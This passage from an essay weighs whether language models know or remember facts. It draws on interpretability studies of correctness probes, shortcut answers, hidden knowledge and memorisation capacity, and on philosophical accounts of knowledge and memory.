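They then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now had an advantage of about 5%, which grew in deeper layers, but there was still no advantage on mathematical questions. The overall pattern was the same with a larger model, Qwen3 32B. A model's activations therefore seem to contain some private information about its factual answers, perhaps from its attempt to recall them, but this accounts for only a small part of the usual scores.

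### Truth or the model's own judgement

Models usually endorse their correct answers and reject their incorrect ones when asked to check them. A probe trained to detect correctness may therefore be detecting endorsement instead. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) argues that researchers can find out what any probe detects only by testing it on cases where the properties it might be detecting do not occur together.

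In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) sampled eight answers to each question from four models and kept the questions that had produced both correct and incorrect answers. He then asked each model whether it believed its answer was correct. In one example, the model gave 197 as the product of 14 and 14, which is 196, and endorsed its wrong answer by assigning a probability of 86% to "yes". Models also rejected some correct answers.

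A probe that detects truth should score a correct answer that the model rejected higher than a wrong answer that it endorsed. Like Marks and Tegmark, Lu built probes from the difference between average activations for correct and incorrect answers. He then tested them on a different subject. In all eight tests, the probes scored the wrong answer higher more often than not, between 57% and 87% of the time.

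Lu recorded the activations before asking for the judgement, so the question can't have produced the signal. He doesn't claim that the signal shows genuine self-monitoring, because it might also reflect how familiar or fluent an answer is, or the model's commitment to it. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports a similar pattern in conversations with Qwen2.5 7B, where a probe's reading moved with the answer the model kept.

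These conflicts may be unusual. Lu chose questions on which the models were inconsistent and kept only strong judgements, so his results don't show how often ordinary answers fall into these groups. The models had at most 14 billion weights. He also tested only simple probes, and a more elaborate one might find a sign of correctness that is separate from endorsement. But his results show that a probe can work on a new subject without measuring truth.

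### Correlating with truth and requiring it

Even if researchers solved all of these problems and built a probe that was right about every answer they tested, they would not have found a factive state, because the model could be in the same state when its answer was false.

One of the four relations in Cheang and colleagues' prompts is "spouse". If somebody remarries after a model's training data ends, the old answer becomes false, but its probe score must stay the same, as with the mayor of Larkford.

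The answer key can also be wrong about the other relations, even though a person's father and date of birth don't change. A DNA test could show that everyone had been wrong about who somebody's father was, including the people who wrote the training data and the editors of Wikidata. The model's answer would then have been false, even though the probe and the answer key both marked it correct. This could happen without any defect in the probe, because its training labels came from outside the model. Lu makes the same distinction when he defines correctness as a relation between an answer and the truth, and self-judgement as something produced from cues available to the model.

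An internal sign that an answer is true is like the needle on a fuel gauge. Drivers sensibly rely on the needle because it is usually right, but it can point to half when the tank is empty. Similarly, the internal sign can be present when the answer is false. Knowing, in the factive sense, requires the answer to be true, so the sign alone doesn't amount to knowing.

### Whether a dependable sign is enough

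Most people who ask whether a model knows something want to decide whether to rely on its answer. They may not care whether the internal state guarantees truth, as long as answers given in that state are true often enough. Similarly, we usually judge whether someone knows the way to the station by how sure they sound and whether they live nearby.

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) shows that an imperfect internal sign of truth can be useful. It describes training three models, each with about 7 billion weights, to write more accurately. Before this training, documents supported only 29.6% of the claims in biographies written by a version of Mistral. This rose to 54.9% after training on Wikipedia text, and to 69.5% after training instead on the model's own writing, with claims that Wikipedia didn't support removed. Using a probe to choose which claims to remove gave 76.6%,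 even though more of the claims left in the training text were false. The probe's advantage over the document check was between 6 and 8 percentage points for all three models on definitions of medical terms, but only 0.1 to 3.4 points on plot summaries.

The paper calls the probe's outputs the model's "beliefs". But the probe was trained on claims that another program had checked against documents, so training it required an outside source of truth.

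A sign's reliability also depends on the questions. We can estimate how much by combining two of Cheang and colleagues' results for Llama. Suppose a probe misses 13.3% of unassociated hallucinations and wrongly flags 7.5% of correct answers, as theirs did at the middle cut-off. Suppose also that it flags associated hallucinations as often as correct answers, and that these rates are the same for famous and obscure people. The table shows how many of 100 answers it would pass.

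| Out of 100 answers about | Correct answers passed | Associated errors passed | Unassociated errors passed | Share of passed answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the most popular people | 48 of 52 | 13 of 14 | 5 of 34 | 73% |
| the least popular people | 5 of 5 | 1 of 1 | 13 of 94 | 26% |

The counts are rounded, but the percentages are calculated from the exact values. For the most popular people, 52% of all answers are correct, compared with 73% of the answers the probe passes, and most of the remaining errors are associated ones. For the least popular people, the share rises from 5% to 26%, so most of the answers the probe passes are still false. A developer who says that the model "knows" whatever the probe passes would be right about three times in four for the most popular people and about once in four for the least popular.

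A developer could set a higher standard, or use the probe only on questions for which it works well. That would be good enough for many purposes, and "the model knows the answer" would be a convenient shorthand. But suppose an answer passes and then turns out to be false. If the developer says that the model didn't know it after all, she is using "know" factively, so that only truths can be known, and was treating the probe as evidence of knowledge. If she says that the model did know it, because the probe's reading hasn't changed, she is using the word for the internal state alone.

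## Correct answers without recall, and encoded answers never given

People can disagree about whether a model knows a fact if some judge it by its answers and others by its internal process. A model can answer correctly without recalling anything about the subject of the question. It can also give a wrong answer while its activations seem to contain the right one.

### Right answers by another route

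A model that correctly completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have learned where Lindgren was born, or only that people with Swedish-sounding names usually come from Sweden. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) objected in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* that earlier experiments, including those of Meng and colleagues, treated every correct completion as recall. They re-examined the 1,209 correct completions behind Meng and colleagues' conclusions about GPT-2 XL. Of these, 510 seemed likely to rely on shortcuts such as the sound of a name, and 365 were about subjects so obscure that the model had probably not memorized the fact.

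They therefore sorted completions by asking three questions:

- Is the completion the right kind of thing? After "was born in", "Sweden" is, but "the" isn't.
- Is it stable? They required it to be among the model's three most probable completions for at least five wordings of the prompt.
- Could a shortcut explain it? The answer may repeat a word from the subject's name, the name may sound typical of a country, or the prompt may favour one answer whoever the subject is, as when "was born in" makes "London" likely.

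Completions that failed the first test counted as ordinary text, and those that failed only the second counted as guesses. A completion counted as exact recall only if it was correct and stable, no shortcut was detected, and its subject was popular enough on Wikipedia that the model had probably memorized the fact.

For the shortcut group, Saynova and colleagues used invented people. A model can't have memorized facts about them, so a confident answer must come from something else, but no answer about them can be correct. The experiment therefore shows how a model uses a shortcut, and we have to assume it works the same way when the shortcut gives a correct answer.

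The researchers then repeated the causal tracing and attention-blocking experiments on each group separately. The table shows what they found in GPT-2 XL.

| Group | Where restoring a state helped most | Largest fall in probability after blocking the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Middle MLPs, end of the subject's name | About 80% |
| Guesses | Late layers, last position | About 40% |
| Shortcuts | No single place | Little or none |
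| Ordinary text | Late layers, last position | About 7% |

Only exact recall clearly matched the account in which middle MLPs retrieve facts about the subject. But when the researchers mixed 330 examples of exact recall with 340 of shortcuts and 330 of guesses, the average still showed the familiar peak in the middle MLPs. So an average can look like exact recall even if two-thirds of the examples are something else. The researchers don't claim this proves that Meng and colleagues' examples were such a mixture.

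Blocking the subject hardly affected the shortcuts, which is odd because a model can't use the sound of a name without the name. One likely reason is that the group also included answers favoured by the prompt, which don't depend on the name. Saynova and colleagues also found that some shortcuts got past their filters, and that the results within a group depended on how probable the completions were. Still, a small network given the tracing results could identify which of the four groups an example belonged to 72% to 78% of the time in the three models they tested, compared with 25% for guessing.

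### Does the sound of a name give knowledge?

In another of their examples, a model may identify Kye Ji-Su as a citizen of South Korea because of the form of her name. Suppose this is correct, and the model has learned nothing else about her. Many people would call its answer a good guess rather than knowledge, but explaining why takes some work.

Philosophers such as Alvin Goldman hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, and this standard doesn't clearly rule the answer out. Suppose users ask about 100 people with Korean-sounding names, 92 of whom are South Korean citizens. A model that always answers "South Korea" is right 92% of the time. If users instead asked about staff with such names at a Toronto hospital, the same shortcut might be right only 15% of the time. So whether the process is reliable depends on which questions we count, as it did for Paul's instrumental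 knowledge.

Even very high reliability may not be enough for knowledge. A woman with one ticket in a lottery of a million believes, before she hears the result, that her ticket has lost. She is almost certainly right, but most philosophers would say she doesn't know it. Many of them add a condition called safety, which Ernest Sosa helped to develop. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. To test this, we ask whether a belief the person formed in the same way would still be true in very similar situations.

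Whether the answer about Kye Ji-Su is safe depends on what we vary. It may well be safe if we vary only her life. Perhaps she was born in Seoul to Korean parents and has never thought of leaving, so she could not easily have been a citizen of another country. But if we vary the person the user asks about, the model would soon give the same answer about a Canadian with a similar name, and that answer would be wrong.

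There is good reason to vary the person as well as the facts. Suppose a student tosses a coin to decide whether there is a greatest prime number, and correctly writes that there isn't. Since this is a theorem, it would stay true however we varied the facts, so varying them couldn't show that the student was lucky. We have to consider other answers the student might reach by tossing a coin, some of which would be wrong. By the same standard, the model doesn't know Kye Ji-Su's citizenship, at least if many of the people it might be asked about have similar names but a different citizenship.

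Robert Nozick proposed a different condition, usually called sensitivity, which requires that the person would not have believed the claim if it were false. If Kye Ji-Su had been Canadian, the model would still have answered "South Korea", so its answer fails. A recalled answer might pass, because the texts the model learned from would have called her Canadian. But sensitivity would exclude some recalled answers too. If Ana Ruiz had resigned as mayor of Larkford this morning, the model would still name her this afternoon, so it may not know who the mayor is even if she hasn't resigned.

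None of these conditions rules out an answer just because the model inferred it. A border guard who reads Kye Ji-Su's passport also infers her citizenship, and surely knows it. Her name is weaker evidence than her passport. Calderon and colleagues have a category for facts that a model gets right only after working through intermediate steps, even though they found no sign in their test that it had stored them. They consider such answers less reliable and found relatively few.

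Calderon and colleagues' test for knowing a fact resembles the safety condition, but it varies the question rather than the world. Rewording a question about Kye Ji-Su wouldn't reveal that a model was guessing from the sound of her name, since the name would still be there. A reverse question would, because it asks for the name instead of supplying it. They also tried to exclude facts whose answers were easy to guess.

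### Measuring answers that a model ranks but doesn't give

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for facts that models encode but don't express. Instead of checking one answer to each question, they gave a score to many possible answers and asked whether the correct ones scored higher than the wrong ones. Their measure for a question $q$ is

$$K_q=\frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{w\in W}\mathbb{1}[S(q,a)>S(q,w)]$$

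Here $A$ is the set of correct answers, including different ways of writing the same one, and $W$ is the set of plausible wrong answers. $S$ is the score, and the bracketed term is 1 if the correct answer scores higher and 0 otherwise, so $K_q$ is the share of correct–wrong pairs ranked correctly. The full definition averages this over all wordings of the question, but the study used only one wording.

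Researchers can compute the same measure with different scores. An external score uses only the probabilities the model assigns to words, such as its probability of producing the answer. An internal score can use hidden states. Gekhman and colleagues say the model has hidden knowledge if the best internal score ranks more pairs correctly than any external one.

Suppose the novelist Nora Feld is married to Tomas Brandt, and the question is whom she is married to. This invented example has four correct answers and five wrong ones.

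| Answer | Correct? | Internal score | Probability of producing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomas Brandt | Yes | 0.90 | 30% |
| Brandt | Yes | 0.70 | 12% |
| Dr Tomas Brandt | Yes | 0.60 | 3% |
| The architect Tomas Brandt | Yes | 0.30 | 1% |
| Ivan Holm | No | 0.80 | 20% |
| Paul Reyes | No | 0.50 | 8% |
| Mark Dell | No | 0.40 | 5% |
| Leo Stern | No | 0.20 | 2% |
| Amir Sadeghi | No | 0.10 | 1.5% |

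Pairing each of the 4 correct answers with each of the 5 wrong ones gives 20 pairs. The internal score ranks the correct answers, in the order of the table, above 5, 4, 4 and 2 wrong ones, so $K_q$ is 15/20, or 0.75. The probability of producing each answer ranks them above 5, 4, 2 and 0, which gives 11/20, or 0.55. The internal figure is about 36% higher than the external one. What Gekhman and colleagues call full knowledge requires all 20 pairs to be in the right order.

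### What *Inside-Out* found

The study tested versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers took the model's most likely answer and sampled 1,000 more. On average, the model didn't produce the correct answer for 64% of the questions, so the researchers added it from their data. Another language model then checked every answer against the answer key.

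The internal score came from a linear probe, trained mostly on questions that the model could answer. Gekhman and colleagues compared it with three external scores: the probability of producing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True). The probe outperformed all three for every model and kind of question. Its average $K$ was 40% higher than the best external score's, but the gap varied from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

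In the most extreme cases, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts. This happened for 7.2% of the questions, counting only those where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

In one real question, Gemma was asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. It never produced "Volvo Buses", the answer in the key. But the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above all four wrong answers, so $K$ was 8/8. Ranking the answers by Gemma's probability of producing them gave a $K$ of only 3/8.

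This example shows hidden knowledge only in a limited sense. A perfect $K$ means only that the probe scored the correct answers higher than the incorrect ones. The scores estimate how likely each answer is to be correct, and "Volvo Buses" got 0.465 and "Volvo" 0.080. A cut-off of 0.5, applied to each answer separately, would have classed them all as incorrect.

The probe may also have relied on a shortcut. The question contains the word "Volvo", and both correct answers repeat it. Saynova and colleagues would flag this overlap, because a model can favour answers containing "Volvo" without having learned anything about the bus. A probe asked about Nora Feld's husband might favour a name of the right nationality. Gekhman and colleagues made such shortcuts harder to use by comparing plausible answers to the same question, but a good ranking doesn't prove that the model recalled the fact.

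### An internal score with an external answer key

In the example of Nora Feld, the internal scores depend only on the model, the probe and the text, but which answers are correct depends on her marriage. If she divorces Brandt and marries Paul Reyes, none of the scores change, but the answer key now has one correct answer and eight wrong ones. Reyes's internal score of 0.50 is higher than those of four wrong answers, so the internal $K_q$ falls from 0.75 to 0.50. His 8% probability is higher than those of five wrong answers, so the external figure rises from 0.55 to 0.625. The internal figure is now below the external one, so by this measure the model has lost its hidden knowledge of whom she is married to, even though its scores are the same.

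The measure therefore combines an internal ordering of answers with a fact about the world, as knowing does on Stich's view. This makes it unsuitable for describing an internal state, but it can still be used to compare scores. Gekhman and colleagues marked the internal and external scores against the same answer key, so the gap they found shows that the probe recovered something the three external scores missed.

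### Is the knowledge really hidden?

They could not test every possible external score, and a better one might close the gap. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) give an example of how this could happen in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They asked a model with 0.6 billion weights whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe distinguished the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96, which looks like a lot of hidden knowledge.

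But the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" already gave an AUROC of 0.89. The model always scored "yes" higher than "no", and the difference was larger when the conclusion was valid. Moving the cut-off raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81% without using its hidden states. In a model with 8 billion weights, the probe's advantage over this score difference was only 0.008.

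A badly placed cut-off can't explain Gekhman and colleagues' result, because $K$ depends only on the order of the scores, which doesn't change when the same amount is added to each. Villuri and colleagues' wider objection is harder to answer. They report that when models write their own answers, ten features of the visible text can predict correctness at least as well as probes do. In the Volvo example, the useful clue may likewise be in the visible text.

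### On the tip of the tongue

Calderon and colleagues suggest that a model may be able to recall such facts only in the right context. They count a fact as encoded if a model can supply it after reading the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it, typically about 100 words. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could do this for 95% to 98% of the facts. But under the stricter four-question test, they failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts without intermediate reasoning, and 11% to 12% with it.

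Rare facts were encoded almost as often as popular ones but were harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited ones. Of the encoded facts, it directly recalled 63.3% and 84.6% respectively.

Calderon and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for something similar inside eight models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They asked each model 500 factual questions and examined the first token of its answer. When the model failed to pick the right token, they checked whether that token was "readable" in the middle layers, meaning it scored higher there than up to eight answers to other questions of the same kind.

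They read the layers with three methods, since each might have its own bias. The simplest converts a middle hidden state directly into word scores, as Geva and colleagues did in the Joe Montana example. The second corrects for differences between the middle and final layers before making the same conversion, and the third uses a trained probe.

| Method | Failures with a readable right answer |
|---|---|
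| Direct conversion | 23–42% |
| Corrected conversion | 33–43% |
| Trained probe | 27–31% |
| Probe trained on random labels | 10–15% |
| All three real methods agree | 10–16% |

The ranges cover the eight models. The trained probe did better than the one with random labels in all of them, so there was a real signal. But the three methods often picked out different failures, so a single figure for how often a model "has" the right answer would be misleading. Ruscio and Thompson don't claim that the model believes an answer just because it is readable.

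The researchers also changed the final hidden state so that it supported the right token as strongly as it typically did when the model succeeded. The right token then came first in 83% to 92% of failures, but the full answer was correct in only 31% to 38%. This edit can't show that the model had the answer, because the researchers used the answer key to choose which token to strengthen. When they matched readable and unreadable failures by how far the right token was behind, the readable ones recovered less often in all eight models, though they call these comparisons provisional.

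Better evidence comes from questions that a model answered correctly in one format and incorrectly in another, though there were only 18 to 45 such pairs per model. Copying a hidden state from the successful run into the failing one, about three-quarters of the way through the layers, produced the right first token 56% to 89% of the time. Copying from a successful run on a different question worked at most 12% of the time. In these cases, the model could evidently retrieve something specific to the fact, but whether it did depended on the format.

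In a separate study with the same main title, *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models the first token of the right answer, much as someone might help a friend by giving the first sound of a word. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers of two or more tokens.

But a cue can also give the answer away. Someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" may guess Paris without having known it. Sok and colleagues therefore compared correct first tokens with incorrect ones that suited the same kind of question and were about as probable. Four models continued the correct start more confidently than the incorrect one in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. That suggests some recognition, but many cases showed no sign of it.

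People with a word on the tip of their tongue usually feel that they know it, but none of these experiments measured such a feeling. *Before the Word* (2026) explicitly limits the comparison to the pattern of failing to produce a name but being able to select it, and doesn't claim that people and models share a mechanism.

### Recall and truth as separate questions

The table gives an example of each combination of recall and truth. "Recall" means using a learned association with the particular subject, so an answer based only on the sound of someone's name doesn't count, even though the model must have learned what such names suggest. Cheang and colleagues call the false answer from recall an associated hallucination.

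| | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Recall** | Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden, from a learned fact about her | Barack Obama was born in Chicago |
| **No recall** | Kye Ji-Su is South Korean, from the sound of her name | Brenda Johnston was born in Portland |

On Stich's hybrid view, the answer about Lindgren can be knowledge if the model believes it and isn't right merely by luck. Gettier's example of the ten coins shows that the condition about luck is necessary. The answer about Kye Ji-Su could also be knowledge, but only if her name were good enough evidence. Neither false answer can be knowledge, however strong the association behind it.

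Williamson would choose the same cells, provided the model understands the question. He and Stich disagree about what knowing is, but both hold that it requires truth.

People who equate knowledge with reliably correct answers would also exclude the right-hand column, but they have less reason to separate the two cells on the left. If guessing from names is reliable enough for the questions users ask, the answer about Kye Ji-Su counts as knowledge on this view too. To exclude it, they would have to require correct answers to harder questions, including some about people whose names are misleading.

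If "knowledge" refers to the recall process, it covers the top row, so the answers about Lindgren and Obama both count, even though one is false. The true answer about Kye Ji-Su doesn't count. Of the four positions, only this one would count a false answer as knowledge, and none would count the answer about Brenda Johnston.

The table classifies answers that a model gives, so it has no cell for "Volvo Buses", which Gemma never produced. If the probe really detected a stored association, someone who counts that as knowledge could say that Gemma knew who makes the bus. Anyone who reserves the word for the recall process, or for reliable answers, would have to say that it didn't. Stich and Williamson would first need to know whether Gemma believed that Volvo Buses makes the bus, and the answer's high rank among the candidates doesn't settle that.

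## What remembering requires and whether a model meets it

A tourist who reads on a sign that Budapest is the capital of Hungary now knows it, but we wouldn't say she remembers it yet. If she tells a friend a week later without looking it up, she remembers it. Remembering a fact therefore requires having learned it earlier, as well as knowing it, and on most accounts the earlier learning must help produce what she says now. This is why Stich, who called knowing and remembering hybrid states, thought a replica could have a person's memory trace and still not remember what the person remembers.

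When researchers say that a model recalls a fact, they usually mean a process that can also produce false answers. "Remember" is harder to use this way because it seems to imply both that what is remembered is true and that whoever remembers it has the right history.

### Events and facts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* (2017) separates episodic memory (memory of events in one's own past) from semantic memory (memory of facts). A memory of speaking at a conference in Budapest is episodic, while a memory that Budapest is the capital of Hungary is semantic. Semantic memories can also be about events, as when a man remembers that he visited the CN Tower as a child only because his parents told him later.

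The psychologist Endel Tulving thought that people who remember an event are aware of remembering it, and he later compared this awareness to travelling back in time. *Memory GAPS* (2024) examines whether the framework he built around this idea also applies to language models. A model's answers can't easily show whether it has this awareness, because it was trained on many people's descriptions of theirs.

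Most of what people say a model remembers would be semantic memory anyway. Suppose a model's training data included reports that a bridge opened in Larkford in 2011. The model wasn't at the opening, so at most it remembers *that* the bridge opened. Pink, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that software agents need episodic memory to work over long periods, because it lets people and animals learn from a single occasion and keep its details.

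According to the epistemic theory of semantic memory, to remember something is to have known it continuously since learning it. Williamson is among the theory's supporters. On this theory, a model can't remember anything it doesn't know, so anyone who doubts that models have beliefs should also doubt that they remember. The main rival theory doesn't have this consequence.

### The causal theory

C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher set out the causal theory of memory in a 1966 article called "Remembering". Sutton and Windhorst (2009), in *Extended and Constructive Remembering*, quote its three conditions, which are roughly these:

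1. The person now represents the past thing, within certain limits of accuracy.
2. If the thing was public, such as a car accident, the person observed it. If it was private, such as an itch, it was the person's own.
3. The person's experience of it helped to produce a state, or a series of states, that in turn helped to produce the present representation.

The causal condition is there because people can be right about their past by chance. Michaelian and Robins (2018), in *Beyond the Causal Theory?*, imagine that Roger goes to a magic show and later loses all memory of his past in an accident. The accident also leaves him prone to making up stories about himself, and one of them happens to match the magic show in every detail. Roger's story is accurate, but he isn't remembering the show.

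Not every causal connection is enough. Suppose Roger told his friend Lane about the show before the accident, and Lane describes it back to him afterwards. Roger's experience is now one of the causes of what he says, but he has relearned what happened rather than remembered it. Martin and Deutscher therefore required the connection to run through a memory trace, a state that the experience left in him. If Lane's description revives such a trace, Roger remembers the show, even if Lane supplied most of the details.

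The trace must also carry information about the event. If a hypnotist at the show had left Roger highly suggestible, Roger might later believe whatever Lane told him about the show. The show would then have caused a lasting change in him that helps to explain his account, but that change would not be a record of the show.

The causal theory doesn't require people to believe what they remember. In one of Martin and Deutscher's examples, a man paints a scene he thinks he has invented, but it exactly matches one he saw as a child. They concluded that he is remembering it. If so, a model without beliefs might remember things it doesn't know. The philosopher Dorothea Debus objects that a genuine memory must influence what a person is inclined to judge about the past, which the painter's doesn't. If she is right, a model that remembers must have something close to belief.

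### Traces in shared weights

Martin and Deutscher's theory covered things a person has observed. Sven Bernecker, who developed it further, also applied it to facts, and for these we can replace "observed" with "learned". A model then seems to meet the theory's conditions quite well. The reports about the bridge changed its weights during training, and the weights now help produce "2011" when someone asks when the bridge opened.

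*Cognitive Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) nevertheless denies that this is true memory. It argues that a model keeps no record of the particular texts in its training data, and that human memory, unlike a model's weights, keeps adapting to new experience. Neither difference seems decisive. A man who can't form new memories after a brain injury may still remember his schooldays. And many philosophers now think people don't keep separate records either, but that each experience adjusts the strengths of connections that many memories share, much as each training text adjusts weights that the model also uses for other things.

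Shared traces are a problem for the causal theory itself. In *Propping up the Causal Theory*, Langland-Hassan reports the objection that many experiences can shape a single trace, which makes it hard to say which of them a person is remembering. Sarah Robins has argued that a theory based on shared connections cannot single out one event. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a defender can reply that the connections produce a distinct pattern of activity each time a person remembers something.

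The objection would be serious if we claimed that a model remembered reading a particular report about the bridge, but it matters much less for the claim that the model remembers when the bridge opened. A woman can remember that Budapest is the capital of Hungary even if she heard it in a dozen lessons and can't identify any of them.

### Copied weights and weights produced by chance

Stich's replica fails to remember the Watergate hearings, but the reason depends on how it came to exist. If engineers built it from a scan of the original, the hearings helped cause its trace through the original's brain, but the replica fails to remember them because it never watched them. *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis* also allows for an accidental replica, which has no causal connection to the hearings.

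For a model, the counterpart of the scan is copying the weight file to another machine. The training texts changed the original weights, the copy preserved those changes, and the copied weights now produce the answer, so the causal chain from those texts is unbroken. Martin and Deutscher didn't require the chain to stay inside one body. They imagined creatures that remember only while connected to a metal box, made in a factory and given to them at birth.

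Whether the copy remembers then depends on what we count as the same model. People normally say that a company has released one model, however many machines run it, and on that view every copy learned what the model learned in training. Someone who treats each copy as a new individual would say that the copy never learned anything. They might still credit it with what philosophers call quasi-memory, which is like memory except that the earlier experience need not have been one's own.

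Now suppose that a program generates random numbers that happen to match the trained model's weights exactly, which is extremely unlikely but possible. This second model would give the same answer as the trained one to every prompt, including "Budapest" for the capital of Hungary. But no text about Hungary helped produce that answer, so on the causal theory the model doesn't remember that Budapest is the capital. Strictly speaking, it doesn't even have a memory trace, because a trace is a state left by past events. Examining the weights couldn't reveal this, because they are identical to the trained model's.

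Developers can also train a new model on the answers of an old one. This resembles another of Martin and Deutscher's cases, in which Kent tells Gray about an accident, loses his memory of it, and later hears about it from Gray. Kent has only relearned what happened to him, but the new model is learning about Hungary for the first time, so it can remember the capital from then on.

Edited models are harder to classify. Suppose researchers who know that Ben Cole is the new mayor of Larkford use ROME to make a model name him as mayor. Cole's appointment led to the model's answer through the researchers' knowledge and their edit. Unlike the random file, this isn't a coincidence, but the model never processed a text about the appointment. Whether it remembers depends on whether having a fact written into its weights counts as learning it.

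### What "memorised" means in machine learning

By one common definition, a model has memorised a passage if the passage is in its training data and the model reproduces it word for word when given the words before it. Researchers call such a passage extractable.

Suppose the local paper misprinted the date and wrote that Larkford's bridge "opened to traffic in June 1911", a century too early. A model that continues the article's first words with exactly this sentence has memorised it perfectly, even though it is false. Unlike "know", then, "memorised" doesn't require the sentence to be true, but it does require a different fact about the outside world, that the sentence was in the training data. If it wasn't, the same weights and output would not be a case of memorisation, so a model that got those weights by chance has memorised nothing.

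Bernecker calls a memory authentic if it matches the original experience and true if it matches the event. If we count the training text as the nearest thing a model has to an experience, the sentence about 1911 is authentic but not true.

Extraction can overstate how much a model has memorised. A model may continue a list of consecutive numbers exactly as it appears on some web page because it has learned to count. Another definition deals with this by comparing models trained with a passage $x$ to models trained without it:

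$$\text{mem}(x)=\text{average of } s(x)\text{ with }x\;-\;\text{average of } s(x)\text{ without }x$$

Here $s(x)$ is how well a model predicts the passage, such as the share of its tokens that the model gets right. If models trained on the misprinted article get 90% of the sentence's tokens right and those trained without it get 20%, the score is 0.7. For the list of numbers, both groups might get 99% right, giving a score of 0.

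But a famous quotation that appears in a thousand training texts would also score close to 0 for any one of them, since removing that text leaves 999 others. It would be odd to conclude that the model hadn't memorised the quotation. Martin and Deutscher foresaw a similar difficulty and said that an experience can be "operative" in producing a memory even if something else would have produced the same result in its absence. By this looser standard, each of the thousand texts may have contributed, even though the model would have memorised the quotation without any one of them.

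### How much models memorise

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured memorisation in bits. They distinguished unintended memorisation, the information a model contains about a specific dataset, from generalisation, the information it contains about the process that generated the data. To isolate memorisation, they trained models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn.

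Suppose a sequence has 64 tokens, each picked at random from 2,048 possibilities. Without a model, it takes 11 bits to specify each token, or 704 bits in total. If a trained model gives each correct token a probability of one in four, it takes only 2 bits to specify each token using the model's predictions, or 128 bits in total. The model has therefore memorised 704 − 128 = 576 bits of the sequence.

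As the researchers added more data, the amount each model memorised rose and then levelled off. For GPT-family models, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter (a weight or other trained number). Their largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, so at this rate it could hold about 5.4 billion bits, or 675 megabytes. On ordinary text, once a model's capacity was full, unintended memorisation fell as the model began to generalise.

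The figure depends on the experiment. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method but trained its models on random labels, and found a capacity of only about 0.78 bits per parameter. It also notes that its measured maxima are the amounts the models stored, which may be less than their design could store.

Even the higher figure leaves little room for a separate trace of each text. A model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens if it was trained on 15 trillion tokens. This estimate extends the result to a model more than five times larger than any tested, and models are more likely to memorise passages they have seen many times. But it suggests that most training texts affect the model mainly by strengthening patterns they share with other texts. Such a model could remember many facts but hardly anything about where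 it got them.

Morris and colleagues describe their method as estimating how much a model "knows" about a piece of data. The quotation marks are appropriate because a random sequence isn't true or false, so a model can store every bit of it without knowing anything in the ordinary sense.

### Remembering without a trace

The causal theory's opponents point out that human memory doesn't simply preserve what people experienced. When people look at part of a scene, for instance, they often remember seeing slightly more of it than was in view. A causal theorist can allow the mind to add some details, as long as others come from the original experience. Kourken Michaelian asks why, if a memory that takes 10% of its content from the experience can be genuine, one that takes none should be completely different.

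His simulation theory treats remembering as a kind of imagining. People remember last week's dinner and imagine next week's with the same system, which draws on information from many past experiences. *Is De Brigard a simulationist?* sums up the theory in three claims: memory and imagination don't differ in kind, remembering doesn't require an appropriate causal connection with the event, and the traces it uses are not the classical sort that preserve a single experience. The theory instead requires the process to be reliable. Roger's made-up story about the magic show isn't a memory, because someone who invents stories about his past will usually be wrong.

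Some philosophers take a position between these two. *Varieties of memory, varieties of reconstruction, varieties of memory trace* describes "trace minimalist" approaches, according to which a person has a trace of the event, but a compressed one that simulation must fill out.

The simulation theory is about how people remember events in their own past. Language models construct each answer afresh, as the theory says people do when they remember, but a model that describes the opening of the bridge isn't imagining something that happened to it. We could extend the theory to facts by saying that a model remembers whatever it reliably gets right. The chance-produced model would then remember the capital of Hungary as well as the trained one does, although it never learned anything. This seems a good reason not to extend the theory this way.

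### Do memory reports always imply truth?

Philosophers who hold that memory is factive, meaning that people can remember only what is true, usually rely on examples like "John remembers that a woman was dancing, but no woman was dancing," which sounds contradictory. Neither theory of how remembering works guarantees truth by itself, since a person can faithfully preserve a mistaken impression. Philosophers who require truth must therefore add it as a separate condition. Others think a theory should describe the process of remembering, which may be the same whether its result is true or false. They have no reason to exclude false memories, even if ordinary English suggests otherwise.

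Liefke and Werning, in *Factivity Variation in Episodic Memory Reports*, argue that English reports of remembering vary in whether they imply that the remembered event happened. Suppose John dozes off after a picnic and dreams of a hippo singing. It is true to say "John remembers a hippo singing", though no hippo sang. Even "he still remembers that a hippo was singing" is acceptable if the conversation is about his dream. They suggest that what such a report implies depends on the original experience. If John saw the event, the report implies that it happened, but if he dreamed it, the report implies only that it happened in the dream.

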